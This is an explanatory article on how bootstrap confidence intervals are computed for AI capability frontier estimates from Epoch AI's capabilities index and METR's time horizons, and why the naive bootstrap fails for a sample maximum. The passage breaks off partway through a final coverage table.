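# Why naive bootstrap intervals can mislead on AI capability frontier estimates

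## What is a capability frontier, and what does a bootstrap interval promise?

A capability frontier is the best score that any AI model released up to a given date has achieved on some measure of ability. Researchers track it to estimate how capable AI systems are, how fast they are improving and whether the improvement has sped up. These estimates rest on few data points and noisy test scores, so they need error bars. Most analysts compute these with the bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. The analyst draws many artificial samples from the data, repeats the estimate on each one and uses the spread of the results to measure the uncertainty. This works well for averages and many other common statistics but can fail for the maximum of a sample, and each point on a frontier is a maximum. How much this affects a published figure depends on what the figure estimates and which part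 of the calculation the analyst resampled.

### The frontier as a running maximum

A benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a score, separates models only while their scores lie between zero and full marks. Models now pass through that middle range quickly, so no single benchmark yields a long trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* by combining about 40 benchmarks. They gave each model one number for its capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assumed that a model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Fitting all these numbers at once puts around 200 models on one scale, including models that never took the same test.

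The research group Epoch AI maintains a public version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The group sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. These units are arbitrary, so scores are meaningful only in comparison with one another. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Each new batch of test results changes the joint fit, so an old model's score can shift slightly even when nobody has tested it again.

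Six models from the second half of 2025 illustrate how such scores determine a frontier. The figures are from the ECI data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Running maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 150.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 146.93 | 150.00 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.29 | 150.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.06 | 153.06 |
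| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 149.97 | 153.06 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 | 155.07 |

The last column is the running maximum, the highest score so far at each date. It changes only when a new model beats all earlier ones, so the two Claude models don't affect it and the other four become frontier points. GPT-5 Pro raised the maximum by 0.29 points, although the 90% interval for its score runs from 148.88 to 152.47.

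The way a dataset records model versions can also affect which models are on the frontier. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data up to December 2025, has a single entry for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.32. That entry kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month later with a score of 130, off the frontier. The newer data list the May version of Gemini 1.5 Pro (127.17) and the September version (132.69) separately, which puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet back on the frontier.

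A running maximum plotted against time rises in very uneven steps. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top of the index for roughly a year after March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Since February 2024 the lead has changed 17 times, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A running maximum also leaves out most of the data, since only 17 of the 149 models in Epoch AI's earlier analysis set a record.

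The other widely used frontier is measured in time, a more tangible unit. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and then runs AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time the task takes a human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the task length at which that curve crosses a stated probability, usually 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours. Measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task set.

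### Level, rate and break date

The simplest number to take from a frontier is its current level, the height of the top step. In the September 2026 data it was 162.48, the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Two models released the following month, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.9 and 1.4 points lower.

More often people want the rate of progress, which is the slope of a line through the frontier points. Epoch AI puts it at 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Time horizons grow exponentially, so METR fits the line to their logarithm and reports the doubling time, which is how long the frontier horizon takes to double. If the doubling time is D days, the horizon after t days is h(t) = h(0)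 × 2^(t/D). For models released since 2023, METR (2026) estimates a D of 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161. A doubling time of 161 days means nearly fivefold growth in a year, and 107 days means more than tenfold. The two scales are loosely connected. When the ECI launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

The third quantity is the break date, the estimated date at which the trend changes. The level can shift all at once, which makes a jump, or the line can stay connected and only change its slope, which makes a kink. A trend with a kink at date τ has the form

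score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

with slope b before τ and slope b + c after it. The speed-up factor is the later slope divided by the earlier one, (b + c)/b. Fitting this form to its 17 frontier points, Epoch AI found a kink on 8 April 2024, with 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it, a speed-up factor of 1.85. The 90% bootstrap interval for the factor runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Progress that became 30% faster and progress that tripled its pace are quite different pieces of news, so a good deal hangs on whether such an interval can bear the weight that "90%" puts on it.

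### The bootstrap on an ordinary average

The method is easiest to follow where it works. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, takes the example of a student who measured the minutes of commercials in ten random half hours on basic cable channels:

6.95, 7.62, 8.233, 8.516, 8.583, 10.013, 10.15, 10.35, 10.62, 11.016

The average is 9.21 minutes. We don't know the true average over everything those channels broadcast, so we want to estimate how far 9.21 is likely to be from it.

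Ideally the student would collect many more samples of ten half hours and see how much their averages differ. The naive bootstrap instead uses the ten values as a stand-in for everything the channels broadcast. The analyst draws ten values from the list at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, computes their average, and repeats this thousands of times. One draw might contain 10.35 three times, 8.583 twice, five other values once each and the remaining three not at all, for an average of 9.27. Hesterberg's 10,000 resampled averages have a standard deviation of 0.416, and the middle 95% of them lie between 8.38 and 9.99.

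The spread of these artificial averages indicates the size of the real error because they scatter around the observed average much as the observed average scatters around the true one. Let μ be the true average, x̄ the observed one and x̄* a resampled one. The error that matters is x̄ − μ, which we can't compute because μ is unknown, but we can compute x̄* − x̄. For n observations, the standard deviation of x̄ − μ is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the population, and the standard deviation of x̄* − x̄ is σ̂/√n, where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the sample. With a decent amount of data, σ̂ is close to σ and both errors follow nearly the same bell curve. The resampled averages are still centred on 9.21, so the bootstrap can indicate how uncertain the estimate is but cannot improve it.

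There are two simple ways to turn the resampled averages into an interval. The percentile interval is their middle 95%, here 8.38 to 9.99, which extends 0.83 below the observed average x̄ and 0.78 above it. The reflected interval, which textbooks also call the basic interval, is based on the assumption that the real errors in x̄ behave the same way. If x̄ may be as much as 0.83 below the truth, the truth may be as much as 0.83 above x̄. Likewise, the truth may be as much as 0.78 below x̄, so the interval is 8.43 to 10.04.

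The choice hardly matters for these data, but it does for skewed data. For 23 telephone repair times with a long tail of slow repairs, Hesterberg gets a percentile interval of 10.1 to 25.4 hours and a reflected interval of 7.6 to 22.9 hours. He advises against using the reflected interval in practice because it extends further in the wrong direction when data are skewed, though it works well when the estimate's only fault is a constant bias.

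### Coverage and consistency

The "95%" describes the method that produced the interval. A method's coverage is how often its intervals would contain the true value if we repeated the whole study many times with fresh data. A 95% method should miss 5% of the time, and Hesterberg insists on 2.5% on each side, because a method that usually misses in the same direction is misleading even when its total miss rate is 5%.

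A bootstrap interval's actual coverage can fall below its nominal level simply because the sample is small, which is fairly harmless because the shortfall shrinks as data accumulate. In a small sample, σ̂ tends to be smaller than σ, and the percentile interval doesn't account for the uncertainty in σ̂. For an average of ten values from a bell-shaped population, the percentile interval misses the true value about 4.8% of the time on each side, so a nominal 95% interval covers it only about 90% of the time. The miss rate falls to 3.6% a side with 20 values and 2.8% with 80. A frontier of 17 points is small enough to have this problem even without any other difficulties.

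Bootstrap consistency is the property that separates a shortfall that fades from one that persists. Roughly, the bootstrap is consistent for an estimate if its picture of the estimation error becomes correct as the data grow. Horowitz (2018), in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, gives the exact version. Let F₀ be the true population and Fₙ the sample of n values treated as a population. Let Gₙ(τ, F) be the probability that the suitably scaled error is at most τ when the data come from F, and let G∞(τ, F₀) be the limit of that probability under the true population. (Here τ is any threshold and has nothing to do with a break date.) The bootstrap uses Gₙ(τ, Fₙ), and it is consistent if the largest gap over all τ,

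sup |Gₙ(τ, Fₙ) − G∞(τ, F₀)|,

shrinks to zero in probability as n grows. For statistics that are averages, or that behave like averages in large samples, there is a sharp criterion, which Horowitz takes from a 1992 theorem by Enno Mammen: the bootstrap is consistent exactly when the scaled error approaches a normal distribution, the bell curve.

More resampling does not fix an inconsistent bootstrap. Ten values allow 92,378 different resamples, ignoring order, so a computer could go through them all, weight each by its probability and get the exact bootstrap answer. Drawing 1,000 or 10,000 resamples at random only approximates that answer. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 draws for routine work and about 15,000 to estimate the ends of a 95% interval precisely, so that two people with the same data do not report different results. More draws reduce simulation noise, but if the exact bootstrap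 answer is wrong, they only bring the result closer to that wrong answer.

### Rates of convergence and the smoothness condition

What counts as "suitably scaled" in the definition depends on the rate of convergence, which is how fast an estimate's error shrinks as the data grow, and which comes up again with frontiers. The error of an average shrinks like one over the square root of n, so a hundred times as much data makes it ten times smaller. Some other estimates have errors that shrink like one over n, so the same increase makes them a hundred times smaller.

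Both rates appear in random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average of 100 such numbers typically misses the true average of 0.5 by about 0.03, and the average of 10,000 misses it by about 0.003. The largest of 100 numbers falls short of the upper limit of 1 by about 0.01 on average, and the largest of 10,000 by about 0.0001. To compare errors across sample sizes, statisticians multiply the average's error by √n and the maximum's by n. Any method that estimates the error from smaller samples has to use the right factor.

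The bootstrap works for the average because the sample can stand in for the population without much harm. The two are never identical, so the error distribution under Fₙ has to be close to the one under F₀ whenever Fₙ is close to F₀. In practice, the estimate must change smoothly with small changes in the data. The average does. If any one of the ten half hours had contained an extra minute of commercials, the average would have risen by six seconds. Maxima and break dates do not always change this smoothly, and Horowitz lists the maximum of a sample among the standard cases in which the naive bootstrap is inconsistent.

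## How are the published intervals on AI progress computed, and which errors do they leave out?

Epoch AI and METR both attach bootstrap intervals to their estimates of AI progress. Epoch AI randomly resamples AI models, so its intervals do not reflect the luck of which tasks the tests included. METR resamples test tasks instead, which leaves out the luck of which models companies released. Both also omit errors that no resampling of the data can simulate, such as mistakes in the human working times on which METR bases its scale.

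### Epoch AI's break date

Epoch AI dated the 2024 acceleration using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The public ECI normally excludes models from before 2023 and models with fewer than four benchmark scores. To get a longer history, Epoch AI also included older models with as few as three scores, though every model on the frontier had at least four. Refitting the index on the larger dataset hardly changed the rankings. Claude 3 Haiku moved furthest, from 97th to 102nd.

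Epoch AI fitted its two-segment line to the 17 frontier points by trying 5,000 candidate break dates, spaced less than a day apart, between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the points' dates. This range rules out a break near either end of the data. For each candidate, the analysts found the starting level and two slopes that minimised the sum of squared distances between the line and the points. The smallest sum came from a break on 8 April 2024, with slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year. In an earlier version, they had fitted the second segment separately and then shifted it to meet the first. Correcting this moved the break by one day and the slopes by about 0.1.

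A line with a kink always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared the two using AIC and BIC, which penalise extra parameters. Lower scores are better on both. The kinked line scored 43.6 on AIC and 47.0 on BIC, while the straight line scored 48.8 and 50.4. These gaps correspond to evidence ratios of 13.5 and 5.7 in favour of a kink.

The slope before the break rests on very little data. Only six of the 17 frontier points fall before 8 April 2024:

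| Model | Release date | ECI | Interval for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 8 December 2021 | 104.03 | 82.31 to 109.54 |
| GLaM | 13 December 2021 | 109.02 | 89.12 to 116.20 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 28 January 2022 | 109.97 | 93.94 to 127.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 March 2022 | 118.62 | 104.25 to 122.16 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.80 | 114.60 to 132.66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.57 | 118.27 to 130.99 |

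The first four came out within 14 weeks, during which the frontier rose by 14.6 points. Over the next two years it rose by 8. The slope of 8.3 points a year therefore averages two very different periods. The early scores are also very uncertain. The interval for Megatron-Turing NLG, a Microsoft and Nvidia model, is 33 points wide, more than the frontier's entire rise from GPT-4 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023, but reports that its conclusions do not change substantially without them.

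Epoch AI describes its resampling twice, in different words. To check whether the kink was robust, it drew 2,000 "resampled frontier datasets" with replacement, each the size of the original. The kinked line scored better than the straight one on AIC in 90% of them and on BIC in about 80%. For the 90% intervals, it resampled "the dataset" and refitted the line "with new frontier points each time".

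These phrases could describe two procedures. In one, the analyst draws 17 points with replacement from the 17 frontier points. An average draw contains about 11 different points, some of them more than once, and every point is a model that actually set a record. About 36% of draws omit GPT-4 and so have no data between March 2022 and February 2024.

In the other procedure, the analyst draws 149 models with replacement from the 149 and computes a new running maximum. An average draw contains about 94 different models. When GPT-4 is missing, a weaker model can take its place on the frontier, most likely the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 121.85. Models that never held the record can enter the frontier, and the number of frontier points changes from draw to draw.

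The first procedure treats the frontier points as the data. The second treats the models as the data and calculates the frontier from them, so it is the only one that takes a maximum inside the bootstrap. Epoch AI's phrase "new frontier points" could mean newly drawn points or newly calculated ones, so readers cannot tell from this wording which procedure produced the published intervals. Those intervals cover the speed-up factor, the break date, the earlier slope (6 to 11 points a year) and the later slope (13 to 18). The interval for the break date runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. It begins three days after GPT-4's release, which was followed by almost a year without a new record.

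Both procedures treat the ECI scores as fixed numbers, so the wide intervals in the table above do not affect the interval for the break date or the speed-up factor.

### METR's time horizons

METR's calculation starts with test results for a single model. As Alexander Barry of METR explained in March 2026, the suite that METR was then using, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of related tasks. An AI agent usually attempts each task six to eight times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve for the probability of success:

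p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task, an 80% chance for a one-hour task and a 20% chance for a 16-hour task. If β is 0.6 instead, the curve is flatter, and the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time drops from an hour to 24 minutes.

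METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts four times as much as a family with one task, instead of 16 times as much under equal weights.

METR computes the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. For each model, it draws task families with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts within each task. It recalculates the weights, refits the curve and records the new horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval. METR resamples families first because tasks within a family resemble one another, so a bootstrap that treated all 228 tasks as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

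For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's original time horizon paper, said in a note for METR that the true figure could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. Intervals for earlier models extended about a factor of two in each direction. The interval for Opus 4.5 was wider because few tasks in the suite were hard enough for it. METR's first suite had about 170 tasks. Adding longer ones for Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026 reduced the upper bound for Opus 4.5 from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times.

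METR fits a line through the logarithms of the frontier horizons. With the first suite, this gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models and none from before 2023, so a figure for the whole period has to combine old and new estimates. The combined estimates give a doubling time of 196 days, compared with 131 days for models released since 2023.

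*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents Time Horizon 2, another update that METR published in November 2026. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the earlier suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR now estimates a doubling time of about 110 days, or roughly tenfold growth a year. This doubling time is close to 107 days, the fast end of the earlier interval for models since 2023.

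### What population do the draws represent?

If the student who timed the commercials had recorded every half hour the cable channels broadcast, the average would have had no sampling error, but a bootstrap would still have produced an interval.

Epoch AI's 149 models are much closer to a complete record than to a random sample. They include most of the notable releases of those four years, and certainly the ones that led the field. The main uncertainty about which released model had the highest ability on a given date is the noise in the scores. Epoch AI's resampling leaves out that noise and instead randomly drops models such as GPT-4, which does not help to identify the most capable one.

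The resampling makes more sense for estimating how fast AI companies tend to make progress. The 149 models are then one outcome of a process that could have gone differently, with other training runs succeeding or other release dates. Most people probably want this estimate, since they care what the rate of progress implies for the next few years. But drawing models one by one is valid here only if the models are independent, and they are not. Companies build each model on what they learned from the last one and consider their rivals when timing releases. Epoch AI's data also list three versions of GPT-4o and four of Gemini 2.5 Flash as separate models. METR handles the same problem among its tasks by drawing whole families of tasks, but Epoch AI does not describe grouping its models this way.

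METR's draws have a clearer meaning, because its suite is a selection from a vast number of possible tasks, and another team would have written different ones. The selection is not random, though. Kwa notes that METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within a year or two. The tasks are also self-contained and a computer can grade them, so they leave out much of what professionals do. Kwa concedes that the distribution of tasks behind the suite is not very well defined. A bootstrap can estimate how much the results would vary with other tasks of the same sort, but it cannot correct for the sorts of task that METR left out. Those omissions could matter a lot. Newsroom America reports that in the open-ended tasks of November 2026, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

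A check by Barry on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much a few tasks can matter. About 15% of the tasks in the suite are public, so a company could have trained its model on them. Leaving them out changed most models' horizons by 5 to 10%, but the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost the entire drop came from the five tasks of RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine learning research engineering. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100% of its attempts on four of these tasks, compared with 0 to 50% for its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry attributes the scores to the model's real strength in optimisation problems. METR's intervals do account for luck in which tasks are in the suite, since the bootstrap omits the RE-Bench tasks in some draws and repeats them in others.

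METR's bootstrap keeps the list of models fixed, and that list is less complete than Epoch AI's. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a full record of the most capable models, because it lacks the capacity to test every release. In mid-2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If a record-setting model is missing, the estimated frontier is too low until a tested model matches it, and resampling tasks cannot account for that error.

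METR also runs its bootstrap separately for each model, although all the models attempt the same tasks. The interval for GPT-5, 67 to 271 minutes, overlaps heavily with the one for Opus 4.5, which starts at 109 minutes, but the two models may still be distinguishable. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy long tasks, both models' horizons come out too high, and their ratio changes much less than either horizon. Kwa confirms that the error bars for comparisons between models are somewhat smaller than the separate intervals suggest, but sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

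### Errors in the human times

METR's bootstrap treats the human time for each task as exactly known, but these times are estimates. METR pays skilled people to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody tried the task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates how long it would take. The longest tasks have the least data. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours.

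Barry measured the noise in task lengths by comparing the times of people who had completed the same task, and by comparing researchers' estimates with times that METR measured later. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the measured time. These errors do not fully average out, because a task is more likely to end up among the longest in the suite if its length is overestimated. Models then seem to succeed at longer tasks than they actually do, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

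Barry tried two corrections. The simple one was to count every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered the horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%. The other, called SIMEX (for "simulate and extrapolate"), uses extra noise to estimate the effect of the noise already in the data:

1. Add random errors to the task lengths, in amounts from small to large, and create 200 altered datasets for each amount.
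2. Refit the model's horizon on every altered dataset and find how it changes as the noise grows.
3. Extend that relationship backwards to the point where there would be no noise.

For Opus 4.6, this lowered the horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. That estimate is very uncertain because the last step extends a curve beyond the data. In the simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes raised the horizon by 150%. Barry concludes that the correction for frontier models might be around 30% but could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, the noise made no substantial difference.

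Another error makes the horizons too low instead of too high. METR leaves out failed human attempts and averages only the successful times, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, about as much as Barry's correction for noise lowered them. Kwa had expected an increase, but had defended leaving out the failures because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task.

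Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%, a modest amount next to their existing width. Systematic error in those times is more serious, because skilled people differ greatly in speed. If METR's testers were all unusually fast or all unusually slow, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A bootstrap over tasks can't detect this error, because the same people's speed affects every resample. One pseudonymous author wrote the post and relied on AI for nearly all the code, so the exact percentages need a second check. The estimate of the systematic error is still plausible, since it follows from how much people vary.

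### The shape of the success curve

Every resample also assumes a logistic curve. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but real models sometimes fail at them. One failure on a task to which the curve assigned a 99.9% chance of success reduces the log-likelihood, the quantity that the fit maximises, by 6.9, compared with 2.3 if the curve had assigned 90%. The fit therefore flattens the curve to avoid extreme predictions, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Barry illustrated this by pretending that Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the pretend results were strictly better than the real ones.

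A coding mistake had a similar effect until 3 March 2026. METR's fitting procedure contained a penalty on large values of β, which made all the curves slightly too flat. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

Barry then refitted the data with about ten other methods. Some used curves that allow occasional failures on easy tasks, and others assumed only some smoothness or a steady decline. The resulting 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon but generally kept it within METR's interval. Barry also compared the methods' predictions by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting its results from the remaining data. A logistic curve with a single slope β for all models predicted best, apparently because estimating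 a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

Task length may be a distorted measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models passed it, as examiners do for standardised tests, and used a flexible curve (a spline) to convert human time into difficulty. The curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but almost flat between two and 30 minutes. A rise in the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Their estimates also predicted unseen results better.

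This affects the trend as well as the individual horizons. In the first suite, the frontier horizon grew sixfold in 19 months, from about five minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 30 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. The curve is almost flat over that range, so this growth corresponds to a smaller gain in underlying ability than sixfold growth would today. Epoch AI also searched METR's horizons for a break and dated their acceleration to October 2024, when the frontier reached the end of that range.

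Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, and METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty. A LessWrong reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, models this variation and finds that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten, and that the data cannot separate several rival shapes for the long-run trend. The author acknowledges that the reanalysis's own intervals are too narrow because they treat the human times as known.

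### Horizons longer than the longest tasks

The intervals are least informative at the top of the scale, where people most want to use them. No task in Time Horizon 1.1 takes longer than 30 hours. Once a model passes many of the longest tasks, the data no longer show where its success rate drops, so the estimate of its horizon relies on the logistic formula. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of METR's longest task, so it depends on the assumed curve and not on anything METR observed.

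METR described the suite as nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), only weeks after introducing it. It added its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026, when it published a horizon for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Time Horizon 2 has longer tasks, which raises the ceiling on what can be measured. But longer tasks are also more expensive to time, so METR has to rely more on estimated human times for the tasks where an error matters most.

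### Why the slope is firmer than any single horizon

METR's main reply to these criticisms is that the individual horizons matter less than the long-run slope, which Kwa considers the most important result. Kwa argues that errors that would make a single estimate badly wrong have much less effect on the slope, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the logarithms of all the horizons shift by the same amount and the slope does not change. If the overestimate instead grows steadily with task length, from nothing for the shortest tasks to a factor of 2.5 for the longest, the slope comes out about 10% too steep.

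The reanalyses support this. In ErnestScribbler's, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Another independent refit, *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, replaced the logistic curve with one that only has to fall as tasks get longer, and found a doubling time of about four months. In the reanalysis that cut the 80% horizons by a factor of ten, forecasts of future milestones changed by no more than about a year, because the cut shifts the whole trend down without changing its slope.

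This protection weakens as the period gets shorter. GPT-3, released in May 2020, had a horizon of about nine seconds, and measuring from there to Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 184 days. If the true horizon of Opus 4.5 were half of METR's estimate, the doubling time would be 202 days, only 10% longer. But GPT-5 came out three and a half months before Opus 4.5, and measuring between these two models gives a doubling time of 102 days. Halving the horizon of Opus 4.5 would raise that to about 1,500 days, or four years.

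METR's line for the period since 2023 uses many more than two models, so a single error distorts it much less than that. But an error that affects all the long tasks would not average out across models, because only the recent ones have horizons in that range, an objection Kwa credits to a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler identified a related bias that can't be tested with the public data. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time would change. Errors like these affect a speed-up factor much more than the long-run doubling time, because the factor compares the slope of a short recent stretch with the slope before it.

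## Why does the bootstrap fail for a maximum?

Errors in METR's human times would distort its estimates however an analyst resampled the tasks. The bootstrap has a separate weakness that comes from resampling itself. It affects any estimate that is the largest value in the data, even when every observation is exact.

The standard example uses numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown limit θ, with the largest draw as the estimate of θ. Horowitz credits the example to *Some asymptotic theory for the bootstrap* (Bickel and Freedman, 1981). We can work out every step by hand, so we can compare the bootstrap's answer with the correct one.

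### The largest of n uniform draws

Suppose a bus runs exactly every θ minutes and a passenger who doesn't know the timetable arrives at random times. Each wait is then equally likely to be any length between 0 and θ. After n waits, the passenger can estimate θ by the longest wait, M. This estimate is always too small because every wait is shorter than θ.

M is at most t only if all n waits are at most t. A single wait is at most t with probability t/θ, so the probability for all of them is (t/θ)^n. The scaled error n(θ − M) exceeds x when M is below θ − x/n, which gives

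P(n(θ − M) > x) = (1 − x/(nθ))^n → e^(−x/θ) as n grows.

The limit is an exponential distribution with mean θ. If the bus runs every 20 minutes and the passenger has waited ten times, the longest wait is more than two minutes short of 20 with probability 0.9^10, or 34.9%. The exponential limit gives 36.8%. Small errors are the most likely, but the distribution is continuous, so the probability of an error of exactly zero is zero.

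Dalitz and Lögler (2024), in *moonboot*, give the exact variance of M as θ²n/((n+2)(n+1)²), so its standard deviation is about θ/n for large n.

### A spike at zero

The bootstrap treats the observed waits as the whole population, and the upper limit of that population is M. It then uses the gap between M and the resampled maximum M* to imitate the gap between θ and M. But M* equals M whenever the resample includes the longest wait. One draw misses the longest wait with probability 1 − 1/n, and all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, so

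P(M* = M) = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n → 1 − 1/e ≈ 63.2%.

Similarly, a resample misses the k longest waits with probability (1 − k/n)^n, which tends to e^(−k). This determines how often each observation becomes the resampled maximum:

| Resampled maximum | 10 observations | 149 observations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest observation | 65.1% | 63.3% | 63.2% |
| Second largest | 24.1% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
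| Third largest | 7.9% | 8.5% | 8.6% |
| Fourth largest | 2.2% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Any lower one | 0.6% | 1.7% | 1.8% |

*When the bootstrap doesn't work* (2017), a post on the statistics blog notstatschat, gives the same limits for the smallest of n uniform draws. The limits depend only on the ranks of the observations, so they hold for any data without ties.

The bootstrap therefore assigns a 63% chance to an error of exactly zero, which never occurs. The textbook chapter *The Bootstrap* gives an example with θ = 1. The scaled error n(θ − M) is at most 0.0001 in about one of every 10,000 samples, but the bootstrap estimate of that probability is at least 63%.

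The bootstrap also underestimates the bias of the maximum. Averaged over many samples, M falls short of θ by about θ/n, but M* falls short of M by only 0.58 θ/n. The bootstrap estimate of the bias therefore has the right sign but is little more than half the true size.

### What the spike does to the intervals

Suppose that the four longest of the passenger's ten waits were 18.6, 17.1, 15.2 and 14.4 minutes. The resampled maximum is below 14.4 in 0.6% of resamples and at most 14.4 in 2.8%, so the 2.5% point is 14.4. The upper end is 18.6, because no resample can contain a longer wait. The 95% percentile interval is therefore 14.4 to 18.6 minutes, which excludes the true value of 20.

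The interval would miss with any other ten waits, too, because it always ends at M or below and θ is always above M. Its coverage is therefore 0%, and neither a larger sample nor a 99.9% interval changes this. Loh (1987), in *Calibrating Confidence Coefficients*, calls the result "totally unacceptable" and notes that it also applies to the bias-corrected percentile method, an early refinement of the percentile interval. Loh recommends estimating an interval's real coverage by simulation and reporting it next to the nominal figure. This would reveal the problem, because the simulated coverage is also zero for any continuous population.

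The reflected interval does much better because it extends in the right direction. The percentile interval reaches 4.2 minutes below M, so the reflected interval reaches 4.2 minutes above it, from 18.6 to 22.8 minutes, and this time contains 20.

The interval covers θ whenever the gap between M and θ is no larger than the distance from M down to the fourth-largest observation, which is the sum of three gaps between neighbouring observations. For uniform draws, these three gaps and the gap between M and θ behave like four independent exponential variables with the same mean, up to a common scale.

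The exponential distribution has no memory: if a gap is already longer than some length, the rest of it has the same distribution as a new gap. So the gap above M exceeds the first gap below it with probability 1/2. If it does, what remains of it exceeds the second gap with probability 1/2, and so on. The interval fails only if the gap above M exceeds all three in turn, so its coverage is

1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8 = 87.5%.

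For uniform data, this figure is exact for every sample of at least nine observations. With fewer, the 2.5% point can be a different observation. The same calculation for other nominal levels, with at least 50 observations, gives:

| Nominal level | Lower end of percentile interval | Coverage of percentile interval | Coverage of reflected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Third largest | 0% | 75% |
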